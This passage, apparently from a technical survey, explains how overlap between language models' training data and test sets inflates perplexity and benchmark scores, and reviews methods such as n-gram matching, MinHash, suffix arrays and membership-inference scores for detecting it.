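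The measure finds only copies that are among the ten nearest neighbours. It also uses the chunk itself as the search query, whereas RETRO receives neighbours of the preceding chunk, so a high ratio means the database contains the text, but the model may not have received it. Finally, the measure counts only the longest shared run, so a chunk that shares four separate 8-token runs with a neighbour has a ratio of 0.125, although half of its tokens match.

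### Articles written after the data was collected

Borgeaud and colleagues also tested RETRO on 23 Wikipedia articles that editors added or heavily revised in September 2021, months after the researchers collected their data. The articles cover subjects such as Hurricane Ida and the tennis player Emma Raducanu. Because an article on a new subject can still contain old text, they used their overlap measure to exclude articles that relied heavily on standard templates.

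Retrieval lowered the largest model's score on these articles from 0.65 to 0.61 bits per byte, or about 6%. On WikiText-103, it lowered the same model's perplexity from 10.65 to 2.22. Bits per byte are proportional to the logarithm of perplexity, so they fell by about 66%.

Given this contrast, "a modest fraction" seems a poor description of the WikiText-103 result, even if it holds for some other test sets. However, results on the new articles may understate how much retrieval can properly contribute. A database collected before a hurricane can't contain accounts of it, but it would normally contain many documents related to an article on an older subject.

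Some of the gain on new articles came from useful related text. For example, one of the new articles is about *Great Circle*, a novel published in 2021. The database contained articles on other novels that mentioned reviews in *Publishers Weekly*, and RETRO's loss on the magazine's name fell sharply when it retrieved those articles.

### Copying or generalization?

Borgeaud and colleagues took the gains on low-overlap chunks as evidence that RETRO combines retrieved text with what it learned in training, rather than just copying. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They rebuilt a 425-million-parameter RETRO and measured overlap for each token instead of each chunk.

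They sorted tokens by the length of the match ending at each one. Suppose the test text reads "her novel received mixed reviews" and a retrieved neighbour contains "the novel received favourable reviews". Then "received" has an overlap of 2, because "novel received" occurs in the neighbour but "her novel received" does not. The overlap is 1 for "reviews" and 0 for "mixed".

Loss fell steeply as overlap grew. At an overlap of five tokens, it was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. Long matches probably also occur in text that is easy to predict, so Norlund and colleagues compared the loss on each token with retrieval switched on and off. On balance, retrieval slightly raised the loss on tokens with no overlap, but it lowered the loss on tokens with any overlap. They concluded that the gains come almost entirely from copying, and that a limit of eight consecutive tokens is too loose to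 rule copying out.

The second conclusion seems right, because a chunk can pass the limit and still contain many short matches, each of which lowers the loss. The first depends on what counts as copying. A neighbour that helps a model predict a name will usually contain that name, so the improvement will fall on an overlapping token. The *Publishers Weekly* example would count as copying under this analysis, even though nobody had leaked the test article. The results show that this model gained little on words absent from its neighbours, but not how much of the gain depended on copies of the test text.

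Norlund and colleagues found an abrupt rise in the number of tokens with overlaps of 65 or more, which happens when two consecutive chunks fully match a neighbour and its continuation. They infer that such duplicates are common in their data. They also searched the validation set together with the training set and excluded only neighbours from the same document, so the search could return near-duplicates from other validation documents. Retrieval lowered loss by 11% overall, with a 42% reduction on code but only 3% on Wikipedia articles.

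Their model was one of the smaller RETRO sizes, and its data was about 2.5% the size of the original's. A larger database would contain more related documents as well as more copies, so the balance between the two could differ at full scale.

### What remains after removing the matches

A more direct test is to remove matching text from the database and see how much of the gain survives. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, did this for kNN-LM, an older retrieval method. At each position, kNN-LM looks up similar contexts in its database, notes which words followed them, and mixes that distribution with the model's own:

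$$P'(w)=\lambda\,P_{\text{kNN}}(w)+(1-\lambda)\,P(w)$$

λ is the weight given to the retrieved words, 0.25 in the standard WikiText-103 set-up. The database was the model's own training text. For the filtered version, Drozdov and colleagues removed every run of eight or more words that also occurred in the evaluation text, along with the surrounding text in a 200-token window.

| Test set | No retrieval | Full database | Filtered database |
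|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| PG-19 (books) | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

With the full database, retrieval reduced perplexity by about 14% on both test sets. Filtering removed about three quarters of the gain on Wikipedia articles but only about 15% of the gain on books. An evaluator who looked only at the unfiltered results would have thought the method worked equally well on both.

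These shares are upper estimates of the effect of leaked text, because the filter also removes stock phrases and surrounding text that could have helped the model legitimately.

Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much larger database, 1.4 trillion tokens, and a modern model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With their standard filter, retrieval lowered perplexity from 4.09 to 3.50 on general web data and from 7.18 to 6.57 on scientific papers. The gain was larger with no filter and smaller, but still present, when they removed every document that shared eight consecutive words with the test text. They infer that most of the benefit for language modelling comes from shared wording. Filtering made little difference to accuracy on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, probably because the database contained fewer copies of its questions and answers.

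### How training affects the use of neighbours

A leaked passage helps only if the model uses it. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) tested how models learn to do this. They added RETRO's retrieval layers to a 345-million-parameter model and trained ten versions on the Pile, each with a different limit on how many tokens, consecutive or not, a chunk could share with its retrieved neighbours during training. At test time, every version received its ordinary neighbours, with no limit on overlap.

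Test perplexity stayed at about 10 for every version limited to fewer than 32 of the 64 tokens. At higher limits it fell sharply, eventually reaching about 5.6. All versions could receive the same kinds of neighbours in the test, so the difference came from training, where the low-limit versions had evidently learned to make little use of retrieved text. The same leaky database could therefore greatly inflate one model's result and barely change another's.

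Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann concluded that token overlap doesn't fully explain the threshold. They repeated the experiment with a paraphrase of the input chunk in place of one of the four retrieved chunks. The versions that already used retrieval then reached their lowest perplexity after about 3,000 steps instead of 5,000, even where the paraphrases had added little overlap. The version limited to fewer than 32 shared tokens also began to use its neighbours. The researchers suggest that word order or a stronger signal from synthetic text may matter too.

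The ability to use neighbours also helped with question answering. In the paraphrase experiment, versions that had learned it gave exact-match answers to about 11% of Natural Questions, roughly twice the share of a version that had not. So a model's tendency to copy from retrieved text can be useful, but it distorts an evaluation when the retrieved text contains the answer only because the test set leaked. The study used one model size and started from a pretrained model, so the threshold of 32 may not hold elsewhere.

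### Near-exact matches in test-time training

Test-time training has the same weakness, although the model trains on the retrieved neighbours instead of receiving them as input. The main concern is near-exact matches, which Hardt and Sun found in their database for about 4% of the 10,000 validation documents they sampled.

A 4% overlap is too small to explain the 18% drop in GPT-2's total bits per byte from test-time training. If the matched documents were of average length and difficulty, predicting them perfectly would lower the total by only 4%.

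Near-exact matches could affect individual sources more seriously. Hardt and Sun do not break the matches down by source, and many could be in code, since programmers often copy whole files. Zhou and colleagues, who followed the original sampling, scored 3,639 code files, about 8% of the 42,916 documents in the original test sample. If every near-exact match were a code file, nearly half of the code files would have one. Even then, predicting the matched files perfectly would lower the score on code by a little under half, whereas GPT-2 Large's score fell by 74%.

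Another result from Hardt and Sun suggests that copied passages are not the main cause of the gain on code. They counted how often each token occurred in a document's neighbours and mixed that distribution into GPT-2 Large's predictions with a weight of only 2%, without training on the neighbours. Token counts don't record word order, so they can't reproduce a passage. Yet the mixture lowered bits per byte on code from 1.95 to 1.06, more than half of the reduction from test-time training, which reached 0.51.

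The 4% figure is limited because the search covers only the beginning of a long document. Two texts with the same opening could look like a match even if the rest differed, and the search would miss a passage copied deep inside an otherwise different document.

### Searching with one half and scoring the other

The standard test-time training procedure has a second problem, even with a clean database. The system searches with the same document it then scores, so the words the model has to predict help choose its training text. RETRO avoids this by searching only with chunks that come before the one it is predicting.

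Hardt and Sun checked the effect by splitting each document in two, searching with the first half and scoring only the second. For very long documents, the first part was as long as the model's maximum input and the second part was the rest. Across the whole Pile, GPT-2's bits per byte fell to 83% of the starting value, compared with 82% in the standard procedure. Results for individual sources typically changed by less than one percentage point and rarely by as much as two.

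This is good evidence that most of the gain did not come from using the text being scored in the search. The evidence is strongest for short documents. For long documents, the embedding model used only the opening, so the standard search used little of the text being scored, and splitting the document could hardly have changed the result.

The control does not rule out leakage through the database. If the database contains a copy of the whole document, searching with the first half will probably retrieve it, and the system will then train on the copy, including the second half. The near-exact matches could inflate the split result about as much as the standard one. Removing the matched documents and recomputing the scores would test for this directly. Hardt and Sun report the split results only for the smallest GPT-2, and Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the control.

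### Training on the test document itself

Dynamic evaluation uses no database and instead trains the model on the test document. The split is essential here because training the model on words before scoring them would create complete text overlap.

The model can legitimately train on the first half of a test document before the evaluator scores the second half, because a reader who has reached the middle also knows the first half. More generally, the evaluator must score each word before the model trains on it.

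Hardt and Sun used the split to compare dynamic evaluation with test-time training. They allowed up to 50 training steps on the first half but reported results after seven, because GPT-2 Large began to overfit after that. Over the whole Pile, dynamic evaluation scored 1.03 bits per byte, compared with 1.07 for the original model and 0.85 for test-time training. Dynamic evaluation did better than test-time training on three sources: two collections of books and the YouTube subtitles. In long texts like these, the first half may be more useful for predicting the second half than any other document.

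However, the dynamic evaluation scores cover only the second halves of documents, while the other two cover whole documents. A second half may be easier or harder to predict than the whole document, so the difference between 1.03 and 1.07 is too small to establish that dynamic evaluation helped overall.

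## How is overlap found when the training corpus is open?

If the training corpus is public, a researcher can search it for the test text, but it can be too large to compare with every test passage one by one. Pythia, for example, was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Practical methods therefore index either the corpus or the test set so that a program can quickly find one kind of match, such as a shared run of words or a pair of similar documents.

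All these methods search for text overlap. Source overlap usually needs no search, because the developer of an open corpus normally lists its sources.

### Shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest check counts how many of the test set's n-grams also occur in the training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, did this with runs of eight:

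1. They reduced the text to lower-case words made of letters and digits, so that differences in capitals or punctuation could not hide a match.
2. They entered every 8-gram of GPT-2's training data into a Bloom filter.
3. They looked up each 8-gram of the test set in the filter.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each turn an 8-gram into a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an 8-gram, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the 8-gram is certainly not in the training data. If all are 1, it almost certainly is, although other 8-grams may happen to have set the same bits. With m bits, k hash functions and N stored 8-grams, the probability of such a false match is about

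$$\left(1-e^{-kN/m}\right)^{k}$$

Radford and colleagues kept the Bloom filter's false-positive rate below one in 100 million. With the best number of hash functions, that takes about 38 bits (just under 5 bytes) per 8-gram, compared with roughly 40 bytes for the words themselves.

| Test set | 8-grams also in GPT-2's training data | 8-grams also in the test set's own training split |
|---|---|---|
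| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia) | 6.31% | 7.50% |
| text8 (Wikipedia) | 3.94% | 2.34% |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 3.75% | 13.19% |

Four of the six test sets share more 8-grams with their own training split than with GPT-2's training data. WikiText-103 is one of them, so a model trained in the usual way, on its training split, had more overlap with the test set than GPT-2 did. Radford and colleagues found one article in both splits. The test set has only 60 articles, so this article alone accounts for at least 1.6% of it. Other matches came from paragraphs that Wikipedia editors had reused across related articles, such as those on battles of the Korean War.

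### How the threshold changes the verdict

Suppose a test set contains the 17-word sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old swimming pool because repairs would cost too much", and the training data contains the same sentence with "Monday" instead of "Tuesday". The two versions share the four words before the day and the 12 words after it. Five of the test sentence's ten 8-grams also appear in the training version, but none of its five 13-grams do, because they all include the day.

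| Rule for counting the sentence as overlapping | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one 8-gram matches | 5 of 10 match | Overlap |
| At least 70% of 8-grams match | 50% match | Clean |
| At least 70% of words lie in a matching 8-gram | 12 of 17 words, or 71% | Overlap |
| At least one 13-gram matches | 0 of 5 match | Clean |

For perplexity, it is better to count this as overlap, because a model that had memorized the Monday version would predict most of the words after the day very well. But even the 8-gram rules can miss overlap. If the training version also had "since" instead of "because", the 12-word run would break into runs of six and five words, and no 8-gram would match, although 15 of the 17 words would still be the same.

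Developers have used very different rules for their own models. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI counted a GPT-3 test item as contaminated if a single n-gram matched, with n between 8 and 13 depending on the test. For PaLM, Google required 70% of the n-grams to match.

Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches, but they can't match short texts. Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *SweCTRL-Mini*, checked for training-data overlap in the texts they used to measure a Swedish model's perplexity. In one collection, 1.35% of 7-grams also occurred in the training data, but only 0.03% of 13-grams did. About half of the texts in that collection were shorter than 13 tokens, so a 13-gram search could not have found them even if the training data contained exact copies.

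They also counted how often each match occurred. In a collection of reading-comprehension texts, 6.82% of 7-grams occurred at least once in the training data and 5.51% at least ten times. For 13-grams, the figures were 3.18% and 0.04%. Many of the repeated 7-grams were probably stock phrases, while the 13-grams were more likely to come from a few copied passages.

Some recent checks are meant to exclude stock phrases from the count. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, uses 13-grams but first deletes very common words such as "the", along with standard exam instructions and other boilerplate. It also ignores any 13-gram that occurs in the benchmark's own training split. This last step excludes wording that a benchmark repeats from item to item, but it would also hide a real copy, such as the article that appears in both splits of WikiText-103.

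*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, describes a tool that indexes the evaluation sets, which are small enough to fit in memory, and looks up n-grams sampled from the training documents. The tool weights each n-gram by its rarity, so a match on a stock phrase adds little to the score.

### Near-duplicate documents

MinHash, the method behind the near-duplicate figures from Lee and colleagues cited earlier, compares whole documents. It estimates their Jaccard similarity, the measure that Borgeaud and colleagues used to filter RETRO's training data. For two documents with sets of n-grams A and B, this is

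$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents directly would be hopeless, since C4's 360 million documents form about 65 quadrillion pairs. Lee and colleagues used 5-grams and the following procedure:

1. Apply a hash function to every 5-gram in a document and keep only the smallest value. The probability that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity.
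2. Repeat this with 9,000 different hash functions.
3. Divide the 9,000 values into 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if all 20 values agree in at least one group.
4. For each candidate pair, compute the actual Jaccard similarity. If it is above 0.8, compute the edit similarity, which is 1 minus the number of single-token edits needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Pairs above 0.8 on this measure too count as near-duplicates.

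If two documents have a Jaccard similarity of s, all 20 values in a given group agree with probability s²⁰. The probability that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

$$1-\left(1-s^{20}\right)^{450}$$

The probability that a pair of documents is examined is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 1.6% at 0.6. The procedure therefore catches nearly all pairs above the threshold without examining many below it.

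MinHash is good at finding texts that share a template, such as the pair of flight advertisements described earlier. Whether such a match is a false alarm depends on the test. A model that had seen one advertisement would be no better at answering a question about where the other flight goes. But its perplexity on the other advertisement would be lower, because most of the tokens are wording the two share.

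MinHash misses partial quotation, as RETRO's filter did. It can also miss near-duplicates among short texts, because changing one word affects up to five 5-grams. The two versions of the council sentence share eight of 18 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.44, so MinHash would almost certainly miss the match.

### Long exact copies

Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find quotations inside longer documents. To build one, a program joins all the documents into one sequence and sorts every ending of that sequence alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Endings that start with the same text, such as "ana" and "anana", are next to each other, so the program can find every repeated passage by comparing each ending with the next one.

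Lee and colleagues found that matches shorter than ten tokens were very common. They inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled that length to set a cautious minimum of 50 tokens. Building the array for C4's 350 GB of text took under 12 hours on one large machine, and the array occupied 1.5 TB. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that supports exact search and can be as small as 26% of the size of the text, which makes much larger corpora searchable.

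A rule that requires a 50-token match rarely flags coincidental overlap, but it misses templates in which a name or date changes every few words. It also misses most very short documents. In the One Billion Word Benchmark, 90% of the documents are single sentences of under 50 tokens, so they couldn't match even if the training split contained exact copies.

The measured overlap for this benchmark depends heavily on the method. The training split contains 13.19% of the 8-grams in the test set. It also contains near-duplicates of 4.92% of the validation sentences, but only 0.019% of the validation tokens belong to a run of 50 or more tokens that also appears in the training split. The use of two different held-out splits can hardly explain a difference of several hundredfold.

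### Code and paraphrase

Code produces many accidental matches. Thousands of unrelated programs begin with the same import statements or contain the same short loop. Requiring a longer match removes most of these, but it also misses short functions that one programmer copied from another.

None of these methods can find paraphrases. If the training data included a statement that councillors had decided to shut the ageing baths for lack of repair money, no rule in the table above would flag the test sentence. Singh and colleagues piloted a search for passages with similar meaning by comparing embeddings, but it missed many relevant passages. Such a search also has trouble distinguishing a reworded copy from an independent text about the same facts. As noted earlier, though, paraphrases probably lower perplexity much less than exact copies do.

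### From an overlap percentage to an effect on perplexity

In the formula given earlier, e^(−fd), an overlap percentage gives at best a rough value for f, the share of affected tokens. It does not give d, the drop in loss on those tokens, so it is not enough to calculate the effect on perplexity. To estimate that effect, an evaluator has to score the model separately on the clean and overlapping parts of the test set.

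Radford and colleagues checked LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, for overlap with GPT-2's training data. GPT-2's perplexity was about 2 points lower on passages with more than 15% overlap than on the others. But only one passage in 200 had significant overlap, and excluding every passage with any overlap raised the overall perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

Sometimes too little clean text remains for a test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that the training data contained almost all of four Wikipedia-based perplexity tests. OpenAI therefore used Penn Treebank as its main perplexity test, because the treebank's texts were old enough to avoid this overlap.

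Even when enough clean text remains, it may be harder or easier to predict than the rest. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which applies OpenAI's procedure to a Google model, warns that the clean part may not come from the same distribution as the whole test. The duplicated text in C4, for example, would probably have been easier to predict even without the overlap.

A second model that never trained on the overlapping passages can help separate the effect of exposure from the effect of easier text. For example, the exposed model might have a perplexity of 20 on the clean part and 12 on the overlapping part, while the unexposed model has 21 and 15. The overlapping text is evidently easier, since even the unexposed model's perplexity is 29% lower on it, compared with 40% lower for the exposed model. Dividing one ratio by the other, (12/20) ÷ (15/21) = 0.84, suggests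 that exposure lowered perplexity on the overlapping part by about 16%.

### Which matches matter?

Singh and colleagues compared matching rules using what they call the "estimated performance gain", a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean part. They tested seven models on 13 benchmarks, measuring the share of correct answers rather than perplexity. For each model and benchmark, they divided the gain by its standard error and chose the overlap threshold that gave the highest value.

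The best rule used only the longest run of tokens that a test item shared with the training data, as Borgeaud and colleagues did in their overlap ratio for RETRO. It detected a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for three rules that added up all the matches in an item. Adding up matches can make an item look heavily contaminated when they are short phrases scattered across unrelated documents.

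Runs of eight tokens worked better than longer ones on almost every benchmark. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, raising the minimum run length from eight tokens to ten cut the share of flagged questions from 67.9% to 33.8%. The largest Llama model seemed to have benefited from overlap on many of the questions that were no longer flagged. On two other benchmarks, the rules flagged up to about half of the questions, but no model showed a measurable gain.

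Singh and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in this method. A rule scores well if models do better on the items it flags, so a rule that merely picked out easy items would also score well. Choosing the threshold with the clearest gain probably exaggerates the gain too. The preference for longest matches is still reasonable, because it held across two model families and most of the benchmarks.

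In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested matching rules by training 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, after removing documents that various n-gram rules had flagged. The removals had no consistent effect on test scores, and some models did about as well as the original with over 30% of the tokens removed. Evidently, many of the flagged documents had not helped the model on the tests.

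In another experiment, researchers added every item of a news-summarization test, with its answer, to the training data. The model's overall quality score rose from 0.597 to 0.700. They then sorted the items using the rule Meta had applied to Llama 2. Items labelled "dirty" scored 0.698 and the rest 0.695, so an evaluator who saw only these two figures would have concluded that contamination made no difference.

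The likely reason is that items in both the "clean" and overlapping parts had leaked into the training data. The overlap percentages were the same for the contaminated model as for the original one, so the labels must not have reflected the added copies. Comparing the two parts therefore works only if the search finds most of the copies. Otherwise the "clean" score is inflated too, and the difference between the parts understates the effect.

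### A suspected leak that did not explain the result

Overlap checks can also rule out training-data overlap as the explanation for a result. Psycholinguists use language models to study how people read. A word's surprisal is its negative log-probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, and people tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly. Larger models predict text better, but in English their surprisal fits reading times worse. Some researchers suspected that this was because the models had seen the experimental texts in training. Many of these texts are available online, and a large model that had memorized them would assign low surprisal even to words that slow people down.

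Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested this explanation on five collections of English texts with recorded reading times:

- Dundee, 67 editorials from the newspaper *The Independent*
- Brown, 13 passages from a general corpus of American English
- GECO, 13 chapters of Agatha Christie's novel *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*
- Provo, 55 short passages of news, science writing and fiction
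- Natural Stories, 10 narrative and factual texts edited to include difficult sentences

They searched for these texts in the part of the Pile that Pythia trained on and in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data with about 8.7 billion tokens. For each position in a passage, their index gives the length of the longest run ending there that also occurs in the corpus. If the corpus were the letters of "hello world" and the passage were "lloyd", the lengths would be 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the longest shared run would be "llo".

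A common phrase can match by coincidence, so they also estimated each run's probability p with a simple model based on five-word sequences. In a corpus of n words, the probability that the run occurs at least once by chance is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

They treated a match as more than coincidence if this came out below 5%.

The only passages that appeared in full in both corpora were from Provo. Most of the heavily overlapping Provo passages occurred fewer than ten times in each corpus, and the other shared runs of over 100 tokens occurred at most twice. Oh and colleagues concluded that the texts had leaked very little. Because that conclusion depends on a judgement about how many copies count as "little", they followed the search with an experiment.

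Researchers divided Pythia's training data into 143 chunks of about 2.1 billion tokens each and compared them with the passages in five collections of reading times. They found 18 chunks that shared no run longer than 11 tokens with any passage. On ten of these chunks they trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters. They then predicted reading times from word length, word frequency and similar factors, and measured how much adding each model's surprisal improved the prediction. On all five collections, surprisal from larger models improved the prediction less. Leakage could not be the cause, since none of the models had trained on the passages.

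Finally, the researchers leaked the texts on purpose by fine-tuning all three models on the five collections for five or ten steps. Perplexity fell and the fit to reading times got worse, and both changes were greater for larger models. A serious leak would therefore exaggerate the trend for larger models to fit reading times worse, although the trend exists without one.

Together, the search and the experiment are strong evidence against the suspicion. The search covered the training data of the large models in which researchers had seen the trend, and the experiment showed that the trend can occur without a leak. Some uncertainty remains for the largest models, because the biggest model in the experiment was tiny compared with the largest Pythia, which has 12 billion parameters, and a large model can memorize a text from fewer copies. The search would also have missed reworded passages.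 The experiment removed text overlap but not source overlap, because the selected chunks still came from the Pile, which includes news and fiction.

### Checking a random sample

A full search isn't always necessary. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) wanted to use GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of text generated by models trained on WikiText-103, and a WikiText-103 model to measure the perplexity of text generated by GPT-2. This would have been unfair if the two training sets overlapped much. OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's data, but copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites could have remained.

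McCoy and colleagues drew 1,000 random 20-grams from each training set and searched for them in the other, ignoring capitalization and any word containing a character other than the 26 letters. None of the 20-grams from GPT-2's data occurred in WikiText-103, while 12 of those from WikiText-103 occurred in GPT-2's data. They judged this 1.2% overlap small enough to go ahead. Given this sample size, the true figure probably lies between 0.6% and 2.1%.

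The two results are consistent because GPT-2's training data is about 75 times as large as WikiText-103, so the same shared text makes up a much smaller fraction of it. If 1.2% of WikiText-103 occurred once in GPT-2's data, a sample of 1,000 20-grams from that data would contain a match about one time in six.

The same check works on a test set. If one of 60 equally long articles had leaked, a sample of 1,000 20-grams would include about 17 from it. The sample would probably miss a single leaked article among 10,000, but that article could hardly change the average perplexity.

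## What can be inferred when the training corpus is secret?

Most developers don't disclose what their models trained on. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) checked the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had a published training corpus. Without the corpus, an outsider has to infer overlap from the model's behaviour, usually from the probabilities it assigns to the test text.

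When the training corpus is secret, arguments about leaks can easily become circular. A critic may suspect a leak because a model has surprisingly low perplexity on a test set, but the most common evidence for a leak is that same low perplexity. It could also mean that the text is easy to predict, that the model is good, or that the model trained on a lot of similar text. An outsider therefore has to compare the score with something else, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that comparison.

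### Scores from a single model

The simplest form of membership inference labels a text as seen if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This confuses easy text with seen text. A model may well have a lower loss on a licence notice it has never seen than on a poem it trained on. Researchers have proposed several adjustments, which Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, summarize:

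| Score | Calculation | What it tries to correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average loss per token | Nothing |
| Zlib ratio | Loss divided by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common program | Repetitive text |
| Min-K% | Average loss on the k% of tokens the model found least likely | Common words that any model predicts well |
| Min-K%++ | As Min-K%, but with each token's log-probability standardized | Positions where many different words could follow |

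Min-K% relies on the idea that unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, such as an unusual name, while seen text contains fewer. Min-K%++ replaces the log-probability of token i with

$$s_i=\frac{\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary at that position.

None of these adjustments fully solves the problem. Zlib, for instance, detects repetition within a text but has no model of English, so its compressed size doesn't reflect how predictable a stock phrase is if the phrase occurs only once.

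### How often the guesses are right

The *HUBBLE* models allow a fair test because Wei and colleagues chose the insertions at random. The table gives the AUC of each score on MMLU questions for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Score | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
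| Loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Min-K% | 0.529 | 0.626 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

Min-K%++ helps most at low and moderate numbers of copies, but its score of 0.58 for one copy is still too low to be of much practical use. At 64 copies, plain loss is enough.

Methods for detecting training data work no better on ordinary training text than on a single copy of a passage. Fu and colleagues compared passages from the Pile's training and test splits using Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. They tried 12 detection scores on each of nine sources, and the average AUC per source ranged from 0.490 to 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. On YouTube subtitles, the model's average perplexity was slightly higher on the passages it had trained on (13.2) than on the unseen ones (12.7).

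Fine-tuning data can be much easier to detect than pretraining data. On one medical dataset, perplexity alone separated the examples used to fine-tune a model from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.994. Fine-tuning made two passes over a small training set, whereas Pythia's pretraining made about one and a half passes over the Pile.

### Why published accuracies can mislead

Researchers rarely have a random split like the Pile's, so they often use dates. They treat Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as seen and later articles as unseen. But later articles describe new events and people, so they differ from the older ones whether or not the model trained on those. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Das and colleagues beat the best published results on several such benchmarks with simple classifiers that did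 not use the language model.

Differences between sources cause the same problem. In a test by Fu and colleagues, Pythia's average perplexity was about 8 on arXiv papers and 13 on subtitles, whether or not it had been trained on them. A perplexity threshold would therefore appear to detect training data well if the training texts were papers and the unseen texts were subtitles. If the sources were swapped, it would tend to do worse than guessing. Fu and colleagues found this pattern when they compared passages across the Pile's sources.

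The same caution applies to the newest technique, active reconstruction. Yin and colleagues give a model the beginning of a text and have it generate several continuations. They then use reinforcement learning to reward those that resemble either the true ending or one of several decoy endings from other texts. If the model was originally trained on the text, they expect its continuations to move closer to the true ending. After the reinforcement learning, they classify the texts that the model reconstructs best as part of its original training data.

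On arXiv papers, active reconstruction had an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.711 for loss. However, the unseen papers were all newer than the seen ones, and Min-K%++ scored 0.374, well below chance. This suggests that the two groups differed in more than whether the model had seen them. On a Wikipedia benchmark designed to reduce differences in date, active reconstruction reached only 0.606, though the loss-based scores were at or below about 0.51.

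Yin and colleagues split a set of olympiad problems at random, fine-tuned a model on one half, and used active reconstruction to tell the two halves apart, with an AUC of 0.705. Subtracting the original model's loss from the fine-tuned model's loss did about as well, with an AUC of 0.703. Active reconstruction may therefore be most useful when no suitable second model exists. It requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on a model available only through an online service.

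### Comparing with a second model

Subtracting the loss of a similar model that never trained on the text from the suspect model's loss removes much of the effect of the text's own difficulty. The ideal second model would be the same model trained without that one document. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) approached this ideal by training many reference models of up to a billion parameters each on web text. Even then, their attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

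Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with new documents. They had paired these documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's original model, trained without the insertions, served as the control.

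With this nearly perfect comparison, the AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the seen ones. Setting a separate threshold for each source and standardizing the token scores raised that share to 31.4%. Without a second model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance.

Groups of documents are far easier to judge than single documents, because the random variation between documents averages out. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of each pair. When Banaei and colleagues compared against the model from before its last stage of training, they needed 87 pairs. An outsider investigating a secret corpus would normally have neither the matched pairs nor such a closely related model, so these figures are close to the best case.

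The experiment also measured the effect of source overlap. Inserting one copy of an arXiv paper raised the model's log-probability by an average of 0.023 nats per token more for that paper than for its held-out partner. But arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.042 nats compared with the original model. If the held-out partners gained about as much, nearly two thirds of an inserted paper's total improvement came from training on other papers. An auditor who compared the two models on a single arXiv paper could easily mistake this improvement for evidence that the model had trained on that paper.

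### Comparing with texts known to be old or new

An outsider can also compare the suspect model's perplexity on different texts, which doesn't require a second model. In *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, Li (2023) measured a model's perplexity on a benchmark and on two other sets of text, one that it had probably trained on and one written after its release. If the benchmark's perplexity is closer to that of the text the model probably trained on, Li takes this as a sign of memorization. All three sets should have the same source, format and length.

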